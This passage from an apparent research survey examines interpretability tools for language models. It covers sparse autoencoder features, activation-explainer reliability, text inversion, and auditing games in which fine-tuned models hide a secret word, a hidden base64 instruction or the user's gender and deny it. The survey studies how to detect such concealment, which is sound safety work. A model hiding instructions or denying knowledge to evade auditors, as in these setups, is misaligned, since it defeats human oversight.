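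These results concern lost activation and don't show whether a feature causes an answer. Lim and colleagues tested causation separately on three kinds of new input: web text from after the target's training cutoff (a temporal shift), financial filings (a domain shift) and prompts that tend to make models hallucinate (an adversarial shift). Their method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, rotates the dictionary towards the directions that the target uses on the new inputs, then refits the feature directions to reconstruct the new activations. This takes about 2,000 unlabelled activations and less than three seconds for the two smaller models they tested.

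The causal score measures how much removing the top 32 features changes the target's output. The method raised this score from 0.74 to 0.96 for GPT-2 Small with a transcoder on the adversarial prompts, and from 0.83 to 1.65 for Pythia-1.4B on financial filings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, the score on adversarial prompts rose only from 0.789 to 0.794, so it is unclear how much the method would help on a frontier model.

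The gap is also an unreliable guide to causal faithfulness. In GPT-2, choosing a dictionary by the gap alone would have meant choosing the less faithful one. Rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the causal score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without the rotation left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85.

The adjustment doesn't change the encoder, so each feature is active on exactly the same texts as before, and a label describing those texts is as accurate as it was. But the feature's direction changes, and its effect on the output may change too. On a prompt where GPT-2 should answer "American", the three main features favoured other words over nationalities before the adjustment (a score of −0.55) and nationalities over other words after it (+1.39). An explainer that takes directions as input would also receive a different vector for the same feature. Lim and colleagues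 report no test of whether the old labels still fit.

Features can also change when researchers train a new dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the result depends partly on the random starting point. It also depends on the dictionary's size. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for numerical quantities may stop responding to dates and percentages once a larger dictionary has separate features for them. The label "numbers" would then be too broad, even though it would still fit every text that activates the feature.

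*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* looked for such gaps by having a model write new texts that closely resembled a feature's examples. In an SAE with a million features, 82 of the 1,347 features with the clearest patterns were active on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor texts did not explain these failures, since people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Features became less reliable on average as dictionaries grew, which is another concern for frontier models.

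### Why rare features suffer most

If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, a corpus of n tokens contains np active tokens on average. If they occur independently, the chance of finding none is about e^(−np). For a corpus of 50 million tokens:

| Feature is active on one token in | Expected active tokens | Chance of finding none | Tokens needed for 100 examples on average |
|---|---|---|---|
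| 1 million | 50 | almost 0% | 100 million |
| 10 million | 5 | 0.7% | 1 billion |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 61% | 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 100 billion |

Real text is less favourable because active tokens cluster. Five of them may all come from one document, so a label could describe that document's topic instead of the feature. Five examples are also too few to write a label and then test it on new ones. Paulo and colleagues' detection test uses 100 active texts per feature.

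Researchers often leave rare features out of their tests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* required each feature to have 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one active token in 133,000. It also dropped features that stopped responding when their examples were shortened. These two filters left 2,061 of 10,000 features. Among these, rarer features were about as reliable as common ones, but a feature active on one token in 10 million had almost no chance of being in the test.

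Some rare features may be wrongly classed as dead. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary met that definition. A working feature that is active on one token in 100 million would have a 90% chance of meeting it too.

A rare concept may also have no feature of its own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A concept that occurred roughly once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of having its own feature in their dictionary, which had about 12 million live features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance.

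The information may still be present when the feature is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Each label would be correct, but neither would name the city. If the rare concept is a way of making a weapon, a reader might find only correct labels for chemistry and laboratory equipment.

Image models have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs had too few examples of purple underparts to learn a feature for them. The closest match retrieved four images, none of which showed purple underparts.

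One remedy is to change the training data. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Specialized SAEs, which use search tools to collect texts on a narrow subject and are trained with an objective that gives rare concepts more weight. Another remedy is to write texts about the concept. If one in 20 such texts activates a feature, 400 texts will supply about 20 examples, however rare the feature is in ordinary text. But those examples cover only the situations the writer thought of, so the label may be too narrow.

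### Why explainers give familiar labels

An explainer trained to imitate labels learns how common each kind of label is, as well as which vectors go with it. In simplified form,

p(label | v) ∝ p(v | label) × p(label)

If a general label is 100 times as common in the training data as a specific one, and the vector v fits the specific label 20 times better, the general label is still five times as probable. If a concept never appears in the training labels, the explainer hasn't learned to connect its vector with the right words, so it will most likely give a common label for similar vectors.

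Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found direct evidence of such defaults. They leave the model unchanged and train only a small adapter, which converts each vector before inserting it into the model's prompt. The simplest useful version is

f(v) = αv + b

The number α scales the vector, and b is a fixed vector added every time. Together they amount to 4,097 trained numbers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding b accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting labels, although b contains no information about the feature being labeled.

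When the researchers inserted a vector of zeros, only b remained, and the model still wrote a confident description. With an adapter trained on one set of SAE labels, it wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics", and with one trained on Wikipedia topics, it wrote "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

Another experiment used capital letters to separate an adapter's default style from the content of its labels. Pepper and colleagues trained the adapter on labels written entirely in capitals. When they inserted feature vectors weakly, every label came out in capitals, and only 13% of the texts written from the labels activated the feature. At a medium strength, 80% of labels were in capitals and 43% of the texts activated the feature. At the highest strength, almost no labels were in capitals, and the share of texts that activated the feature fell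 to 25%. The adapter therefore falls back on its default when the vector is weak, while a vector that is too strong disrupts the description.

A default label can also get a good score. For one feature of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the label "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" scored 0.95 on detection, but none of the texts written from it activated the feature. The label "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" (SIMD is a specialised kind of processor instruction) scored only 0.17 on detection, but every text written from it activated the feature. Pepper and colleagues picked this example because the two tests disagreed strongly, so it isn't typical.

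Explainers can sometimes write a better label than any they have seen for similar features. In an example from Pepper and colleagues, one feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and only 2% of texts written from that label activated it. The adapter, which had not trained on this feature, described event listeners and callback functions in code, and 98% to 100% of texts written from its descriptions activated the feature. Across the 70B model's features, the success rate was 70% for the best adapter's labels and 50% for the existing ones. Part of this gain came from having several candidates to choose from, since paraphrases of the existing labels reached 60%. The result is still more favourable than that of He and colleagues, whose explainer was no better than the labels it trained on after imitation alone. In the code example, though, the model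 could already produce the right words and only had to connect them to a new vector.

### Simpler adapters usually transfer better

Pepper and colleagues also tested each adapter on kinds of vector it had not trained on. Two of their datasets contain SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, one from Llama Scope and the other from the company Goodfire. The third contains directions for Wikipedia topics, which they made by processing prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" and subtracting the average activation. For SAE features, the table gives the percentage of texts written from the label that activated the feature at all. For topics, it gives the percentage for which the description matched the right topic best, out of about 50,000. The "larger" SAE adapters add about half a million trained numbers, and the "full" adapter replaces α with a matrix of 16.8 million:

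| Trained on | Adapter | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Simple | 46.1 | 52.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama Scope | Larger | 44.6 | 42.1 | 0.8 |
| Goodfire | Simple | 47.6 | 59.2 | 8.4 |
| Goodfire | Larger | 43.6 | 55.2 | 2.8 |
| Topics | Simple | 39.3 | 47.0 | 79.4 |
| Topics | Full | 22.1 | 32.0 | 93.7 |
| No training | – | 30.1 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Changing to another SAE did little harm to the simple adapters. Changing from SAE features to topics did much more harm, even though both kinds of vector came from the same model. The full adapter was the best on topics but did worse on SAE features than no training. A developer who chose an explainer by its score on familiar data would have picked the one that transferred worst.

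The full adapter is large enough to memorise SAE features. When Pepper and colleagues trained it on Llama Scope, its loss (lower is better) was 0.64 on the training features and 1.74 on new ones. The best adapter, with about half a million trained parameters, reached 1.62 on new features. SAE features point in almost every direction of the 4,096-dimensional space, so a large matrix can treat each one separately. Over 90% of the variation in the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, which leaves less room for memorising.

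Simpler adapters do not always do better on unfamiliar features. On Gemma-2-9B, adapters trained on topics were tested on SAE features. The simple adapter scored 17.1, a larger one 26.1 and the full one 16.5, all below the untrained method's 28.5. Pepper and colleagues also trained an explainer by LoRA fine-tuning. It did about as well as their adapters on familiar data, but they report no transfer scores for it, so it is unclear whether fine-tuned explainers, which most of this research uses, do as badly on unfamiliar features as the full adapter.

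An explainer can also respond to unfamiliar vectors with the kind of answer it learned in training. Pepper and colleagues gave the target model questions with an unstated middle step, such as the birthplace of the philosopher who wrote *The Republic*, where the model must first identify Plato. They looked for the missing name in descriptions of the model's activations. The adapter trained on topics produced it at least once for 91% of the questions, compared with 66% for the adapter trained on SAE features and 56% without training. The SAE-trained adapter often named the current token instead. Many SAE features respond to particular tokens, so that answer would have been right for much of its training data.

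### Do safety-relevant features keep their meaning?

The most hopeful evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues, who trained their SAEs only on text but found that features other than the Golden Gate Bridge one also responded to images. A feature for security flaws in code was active on images of people bypassing security measures, and one for software backdoors was active on images of hidden cameras. These labels therefore still applied to inputs very different from the SAEs' training data.

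Templeton and colleagues also found features that respond to both abstract discussion and concrete cases. For example, the security feature is active on general discussion of vulnerabilities and on code that contains one. If this holds widely, an SAE trained on discussions of a danger could help detect real instances, even if its training data contained none. The researchers call these observations very preliminary and caution against inferring too much from them.

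The researchers did not measure what share of features generalise in this way, and they say they had difficulty measuring how reliably features respond to matching text. They had to filter out some features that responded strongly to many images regardless of content. Features for Python code often worked on Java, a related language, but not on the more distant Haskell. Claude 3 Sonnet was a commercial model, so these examples are more relevant to frontier models than most, but a few successful examples aren't enough to estimate how often features fail to generalise.

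Studies of safety features show that much depends on the examples. *ConceptGuard* (2025) looked for features related to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Most features were almost never active. Of the 134 with rich meanings, 131 responded strongly to prompts in the category "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". A label naming that category would fit nearly all of them but would not distinguish fraud from explosives. The SAE came from the model's first layer, though, and later layers may separate such topics better.

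*SAFER* (2025) selects features in a reward model, which rates a chatbot's answers during training. It keeps features whose activity differs strongly between preferred and rejected answers, then has GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety. Only those with the top rating get the label "safety-related". If none of the answers involves a particular danger, the feature for that danger will probably show no difference, so GPT-4o will never rate it.

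Monitoring can use SAE features without labels. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn which features are normally active on safe text and flag unusual combinations. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, using SAE features instead of ordinary activations raised one method's average score from 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence on supervised classifiers is more mixed. The same paper cites a finding that SAE features rarely beat ordinary activations, but can when inputs shift or examples are scarce. Lim and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind report in which SAE features did worse on shifted inputs. An unsupervised detector could flag a danger that nobody has labelled, but someone would still have to work out what the unusual features represent.

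## Does the explainer read the target, or answer from its own knowledge?

An explainer can correctly answer a question about a target model without learning anything from it. The explainer may recover the target's input text from the activations and answer from that, or it may already know the answer. On standard fact tests, a model that sees only the text does as well as a trained explainer that reads the activations. When researchers taught a target invented facts that its explainer had never seen, the explainer scored zero, though the facts may not have been in the activations it read. A later explainer does better on a similar test but still misses most of the facts.

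### Two ways to be right without reading the target

Suppose a target processes a sentence about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and an explainer has to name the country's official currency from the target's activations. The activations may contain the answer because the target linked the coin to the New Zealand dollar. But the explainer could also recover only the words "New Zealand" and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. The answer is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the target linked the coin to the dollar.

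In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call it text inversion when an explainer reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers only from that reconstruction, and they say this makes activation oracles hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, the main study of the problem, examines whether explainers reveal anything that people could not learn by prompting. This is a separate question from whether a model labels its own features better than another model can.

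Developers often train explainers to recover text, as in the word-prediction task for activation oracles. In a discussion of that work, Karvonen and colleagues explain that this task would be trivial for a model that could see the text, and is useful training only because the oracle must work from activations. For the yes-or-no questions, they mostly gave the oracle a single activation, because an oracle that receives the whole sequence can answer many of them by recovering the text from the activations (text inversion).

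### A text-only model does as well

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, a similarly sized model from Mistral. In the main tests, the target and the explainer were copies of the same model.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a model on activations paired with questions and answers. Its explainer receives the activations of every token in the text. Patchscopes needs no training. It inserts the last token's activation into a model that is completing a prompt such as "The official currency of". The researchers inserted each activation at all 32 layers of Llama in turn and counted a question as answered correctly if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer.

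The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. An output was correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without any activations. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama. Its last column comes from a further experiment, in which the model answered from text that the researchers had rebuilt from the activations:

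| Fact | LatentQA explainer | Patchscopes | Original text | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

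The LatentQA explainer and the text-only model both averaged 0.64. For Ministral, the text-only model scored 0.68 and the explainer 0.61. The explainer did significantly better on both kinds of question about athletes, but the 20-token limit favored it, because it had learned to answer briefly and the chat model often didn't.

The text-only model is a copy of the target, Llama, so it has the same knowledge. An explainer that perfectly reported that knowledge would score about as well as the text-only model, although the paper argues that access to it should give the explainer an advantage. The tie therefore doesn't prove that the explainer failed to use the target's knowledge, because these questions can't distinguish an explainer that reads that knowledge from one that reads only its input.

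The researchers trained a separate model to rebuild text from activations, using 8.8 million passages and their layer-15 activations. Given every token's activations, this model reproduced the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. A chat model that answered from the rebuilt text matched the LatentQA explainer's average score. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to account for the explainer's whole score, though this doesn't prove that the explainer answers by recovering the text.

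A single activation preserves much less. The best reconstruction from the last token of "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". A model answering from such reconstructions still averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 for Patchscopes using the same layer and only one insertion.

Some tests on larger models have the same weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an evaluation of several explainers on Qwen3.6-27B. The evaluation's designers chose many of the tasks because they could infer from the prompt what the model should be representing. A language model that read only the prompt was again a strong competitor.

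### Why accuracy collapsed across model families

An explainer can use its own knowledge only if it can tell what the text is about. Ministral, when trained to read Llama's activations, had an accuracy of 0.00 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for the Llama explainer. On the other five kinds of fact, Ministral scored between 0.05 and 0.20.

Ministral had the necessary knowledge, since it named 85% of the currencies correctly when given the text. It apparently couldn't recover the details from Llama's activations. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave the dish's country of origin as Japan. For one about a battalion in Vietnam, it described a new species of butterfly from Australia. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate failure, but they report that most outputs were far from the correct answer. On questions like those in its training data, however, Ministral's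 descriptions were fairly accurate.

The researchers acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* later succeeded in reading across families, which supports this. That paper attributes its explainer's remaining weakness on specific facts to small errors in aligning the two models. The fall to zero is therefore evidence about one training method, not evidence that reading across families is impossible.

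### Facts that only the target has learned

To separate the target's knowledge from the explainer's, the researchers invented 72 people, each with a home country and five favourites: a food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each person and trained the target on them. This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

- In the original version, the facts suit the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket.
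- In the shuffled version, the facts belong to other people in the set. Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- In the invented version, even the words are new. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

The target then processed "My name is", followed by a person's name, and the explainer answered questions about that person. The last column shows how often the target completed sentences about the invented people correctly:

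| Fact | Explainer, original | Explainer, shuffled | Explainer, invented | Target, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

These are results for the LatentQA explainer. Patchscopes also scored zero on every question about the invented version. On the shuffled version, it got 24% of sports and 27% of board games right, but this was probably luck, because there are few common sports and board games and Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question. A chat model that made 32 attempts without any activations got 19% right in both categories.

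The shuffled version also shows that the explainer answered mostly from its own knowledge. When it read the target that had learned the shuffled facts, it named the country from the original version 94% of the time and the country the target had learned only 3% of the time. For example, it would typically have said that Mohammad Aziz was from Pakistan, although the target had learned that he was from France.

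The researchers conclude that the explainer was relying on its own knowledge, but it may instead have correctly read the name's association with Pakistan from the target's activations. The target started out as a Llama model too, and probably still had that association after learning about France. Either way, anyone who relied on the explainer's answer would have been wrong about what the target had learned.

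Another test kept the explainer fixed and changed the target, which made almost no difference. With Patchscopes, an ordinary Llama chat model gave the shuffled facts 1% to 3% of the time when it read an ordinary Llama, and 2% to 3% of the time when it read the target that had learned them. Accuracy reached 35% only when the explainer had learned the facts as well.

### Teaching the facts to the explainer

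In the reverse test, the researchers created a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible answers to each question, and trained the explainer, but not the target, on facts about them. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, because the target had no information about these people. The LatentQA explainer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, with an average of 0.27, and Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50.

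Some of these answers may have been guesses. If ten answers were equally common, one guess would be right 10% of the time, and 32 guesses would be much more likely to include the right answer. But the target had never encountered the invented words, so the explainer must have supplied them itself. A user would have believed that the target knew things it didn't.

When the target had learned the facts and the explainer had learned about only some of the people, the LatentQA explainer averaged 0.24 on the others. The researchers attribute this to the knowledge the two models had in common. But the explainer hadn't learned the facts about these people, so any accuracy above the rate of guessing should have come from the target. An explainer may be able to read a fact from activations once it has learned the relevant words, but the result is too close to what guessing might achieve to be sure.

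The wording of a question can also influence the answer. When the researchers asked about the text on the New Zealand coin and added that the official currency must be the shekel, the explainer agreed. When they suggested the forint but said they weren't sure, it answered the New Zealand dollar. Even harmless rewording lowered the LatentQA explainer's accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points. An auditor who mentions a suspicion in the question may therefore get a false confirmation.

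### Could the facts have been missing from the activations?

A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer failed to read the target, because even a perfect explainer would score zero if the facts weren't in the activations it received. A model stores facts in its weights and may retrieve one only when the text calls for it. The explainer read activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which gives the target little reason to retrieve a favourite food. The researchers checked that the target knew the facts, but they used different prompts, such as the person's name followed by "likes to". This check shows that the target had learned the facts, but not that they were in the activations the explainer received.

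The scoring was also strict. An explainer got credit only if it produced a word such as "Zephyrball", which it had never seen. It would have received no credit for correctly describing the person's favourite as some kind of ball game.

The researchers partly addressed the first problem with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact directly from an activation. They trained it on 160 people from the larger invented set and tested it on the other 40, using the last token of the same "My name is" prompt. Its accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.38 and averaged 0.25.

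The facts had no connection to the names, so accuracy above chance suggests that the activations contained some information about the facts. The probe's accuracy doesn't show how much, because the probe had about 16 people per answer to learn from and 4,096 numbers per activation, and could easily have missed information that was there. The accuracy is also imprecise, since there were 40 test people and each prediction changes it by 2.5 points. For countries, the target itself was right only 20% of the time, so the probe's 18% may be close to the best possible.

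The probe also used a different set of people from the test on which the explainers scored zero, so it can't show that the facts were available to those explainers. Researchers could settle this by training a probe on the same target and activations, with enough people for each answer. They could also take activations from a prompt that makes the target retrieve the fact, such as "Gravos Brixuna's favourite food is". But if the target completes the sentence, an auditor can read the answer directly. An explainer is most useful when the target retrieves the fact but doesn't state it.

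### A later explainer does better

In the most direct reply to these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on a new version of PersonaQA. The original dataset isn't public, so they built their own with guidance from the original's creators. It has 100 people with shuffled facts and 500 texts about each person. They chose the shuffled version because it uses words already in the oracle's vocabulary, and the answers can't be guessed from the people's names.

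The oracles were trained on activations from the ordinary version of each model, then tested on activations from a copy that had learned the PersonaQA facts. On the open models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, though oracles trained on less varied data did about as well. Haiku is the only commercial model with a PersonaQA result, and it was one of Anthropic's smaller models.

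The oracles can't have found these facts by text inversion, because the text contained only a name. They could still have raised their scores by guessing common answers. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one of them would be right 3% to 5% of the time, and more often for a popular sport. The rise to 14% is therefore reasonable evidence that the oracles read something from the targets. Testing the same oracle on each target before the target learned the facts would show how much of the score comes from guessing.

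Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that a perfect oracle would score close to 100%. Their targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing gets 50%. The researchers suggest that the targets may not have represented the facts robustly in their activations. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen scored higher than their targets.

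### When recovering text is useful

Text inversion can still be informative, because it shows what an activation contains. An auditor usually has the whole conversation, but may want to know which parts of it the target still represents at a particular token. If an explainer can recover an earlier instruction from that token's activation, the target still represents the instruction there, though it won't necessarily act on it.

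Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective as their oracle, but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. This text-only model performed about as well as the oracle. They ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They argue that if the result held for every task, oracles would have no advantage over a text-only model for monitoring, but would still help to show whether a specific activation contains some piece of information, and could help to audit other models.

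The text-only model in this comparison was also a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations when it reads the text. Its success would show that a monitor doesn't need the target's activations, but not that the answer is obvious from the words. A small explainer from another family might not have this advantage.

In another test, Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon its current line of reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered the same question from the full text, but still low.

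Better training questions may discourage text inversion. Bauer and colleagues object that the LatentQA dataset asks about details of complicated prompts, and that many of these details are hard to recover from the activations. They suspect that this teaches explainers to reconstruct the text or guess. For their own dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the target's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part, aiming for questions that are hard to answer from the first part's words but might be answerable from the first part's activations. Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the average score on the team's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where chance is 0. Much of that gain could reflect more specific answers, so it doesn't by itself show that the oracle relies less on the text.

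### Why the problem is worse for larger targets

The PersonaQA researchers had to create a gap between what the target and the explainer knew. With a small explainer and a frontier target, the gap would already exist. Suppose the target can answer 900 questions about a technical subject, and the explainer can answer 600 of them. If the explainer recovers the text perfectly but answers only from its own knowledge, it will match the target on those 600 questions (67%) and on none of the other 300.

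A test could easily hide this if its questions came mostly from common knowledge. Nearly all of them would be among the 600, and the explainer would look almost perfect. An auditor gains little from those answers, because the explainer could have given them without the target. The auditor is more likely to care about the other 300, which could include facts from newer or private training data and specialised knowledge that makes the target dangerous.

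The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a developer removes texts about a dangerous chemical process from the target's training data, then checks the result with an explainer that has learned about the process. The explainer might describe the process and give the impression that the target knows it. The experiment with the taught explainer produced this kind of false report about invented foods.

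Many audit questions, such as whether a model suspects a test or doubts a statement, don't depend on facts the explainer has never seen. A small explainer can understand these questions, but it may guess the target's state from the text. In an informal trial, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her* and asked the oracle whether Qwen3-8B was confident in each statement. The description contained three errors, and the oracle flagged two of them and one correct statement. It could have flagged the same errors from its own knowledge of the film, without detecting any doubt in the target. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well.

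*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* suggests telling these cases apart by collecting inputs that the two models answer differently, then checking whether the explainer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. Such inputs should be easy to find for a small explainer and a frontier target. The published experiments used explainers and targets of about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers leave the effect of model size to future work.

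## Can explainers find hidden or safety-relevant information?

Explainers can find some of what a model has learned to hide, at least when researchers planted the secret. Activation oracles have recovered secret words and hidden instructions that the target model never stated, although none of their training examples came from a model with a secret. They have been much less useful for questions about ordinary reasoning, such as whether a model is flattering the user or why it is about to change its approach. An oracle can also learn to ignore the secret it is meant to find. Nearly all these results come from open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

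### Finding planted secrets

The strongest evidence that explainers generalise comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who built oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained the oracles to predict nearby text, answer yes-or-no questions and answer questions about system prompts, using only activations from the ordinary version of each model.

The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned copies of those models in auditing games, where a model has a known secret and an auditor tries to uncover it. Three of the games came from earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues:

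- In Taboo, a model gives clues to a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. There are 20 models, each with its own word.
- In the gender game, a model answers as if the user were a man (or a woman) but denies knowing the user's gender.
- In the hidden-instruction game, the prompt contains an instruction in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction without revealing it.

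For each game, the researchers told the target to reveal the secret, and it gave a harmless reply. They gave the oracle the activations from this prompt along with a direct question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

Given activations from the whole prompt, the oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method (one that reads the model's internals). It recovered the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In the gender game, it was right 97% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and again beat the earlier white-box methods.

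The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method on Taboo and gender. That method, which uses only prompts and replies, starts the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the target finish it. The black-box method did better than the oracle on hidden instructions, because the right prompt could make the target reveal them.

The oracle was much simpler to use than the earlier methods, some of which needed several steps tuned for each game. But its results also depended on choices that are easier to make when you know the correct answer, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each game and used the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. The oracle did noticeably better on Taboo with a single activation from the start of the target's reply, and better on the other games with activations from the whole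 prompt. In all three games, activations from halfway through the target's layers gave better results than those from three quarters of the way through.

For the fourth game, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad financial, medical or extreme-sports advice. Such training sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The team gave each fine-tuned model and its original version the same harmless request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle described the differences. A GPT-5 agent read ten of these descriptions, questioned both models and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning.

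A grading model scored the hypotheses from 1 to 5. Hypotheses based on the oracle averaged about 2, the same as those based on a specialised method for reading activation differences and slightly more than those from an agent that could only talk to the models. To score 2, the agent only had to identify the general topic, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. Higher scores may have been impossible, because half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models became clearly misaligned on other subjects. The game therefore shows that an oracle can help find the subject of a model's fine-tuning, but not that it can recognise a dangerous model.

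### The gain from more varied training data

Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with oracles trained on one, two or all three kinds of example. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle trained on all three kinds did best in 10 and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

Adding a dataset also adds examples, so the researchers separated the effects of data variety and quantity on Qwen3-8B. They trained one oracle on 400,000 questions about system prompts and classification, and another on 400,000 examples from the full mixture, 60% of which were text prediction. The second oracle did better on most measures, even though its training data contained far fewer questions and answers. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

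The benefit of more varied training data depended on the model. On Qwen3-8B, the gains on Taboo and on planted facts about people were large. On the original three games, which used Gemma and Llama, an oracle trained only on system prompts was already about as good as the best earlier white-box methods, but its training was less stable. It scored 91% on the gender game with the best learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and 65% with the second best, while the full mixture gave similar results at nearly every rate. The researchers also tried adding questions about SAE features, with labels that cost about $1,000, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity.

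### Reading ordinary reasoning

Models with planted secrets are unusual, so Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on more realistic tasks in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They took most of their activations from Qwen3-32B as it worked through problems step by step.

Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. The researchers asked 77 questions about 33 of the target's solutions, and a judge model rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. One typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its initial calculation, which could be true of almost any arithmetic problem. More specific answers were often wrong. The oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA" when the problem was about arranging plates, and it mentioned eggs laid by hens when the problem was about melting ice cubes.

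Three tests were designed so that text inversion (recovering the nearby text) would not help. In the simplest, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. It kept giving the same numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. The target may not have computed the harder answers in advance, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1.

The second test used 25 pairs of puzzles, one complete and the other lacking a necessary fact. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. The researchers picked 54 neutral fragments from the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the target was missing information. In the third condition below, the target received the incomplete puzzle, but the researchers inserted the fragment from its reasoning on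 the complete one:

| Puzzle | Fragment comes from | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reasoning on the complete puzzle | 59% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning on the incomplete puzzle | 78% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning on the complete puzzle | 57% |

The first and third conditions have identical tokens where the oracle reads, but the target's situation differs. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. This suggests that it relied mainly on the words, though the target's activations on such neutral words may have carried no sign of the missing fact. A probe on these activations could have settled the question, but Jakkli and colleagues don't report one.

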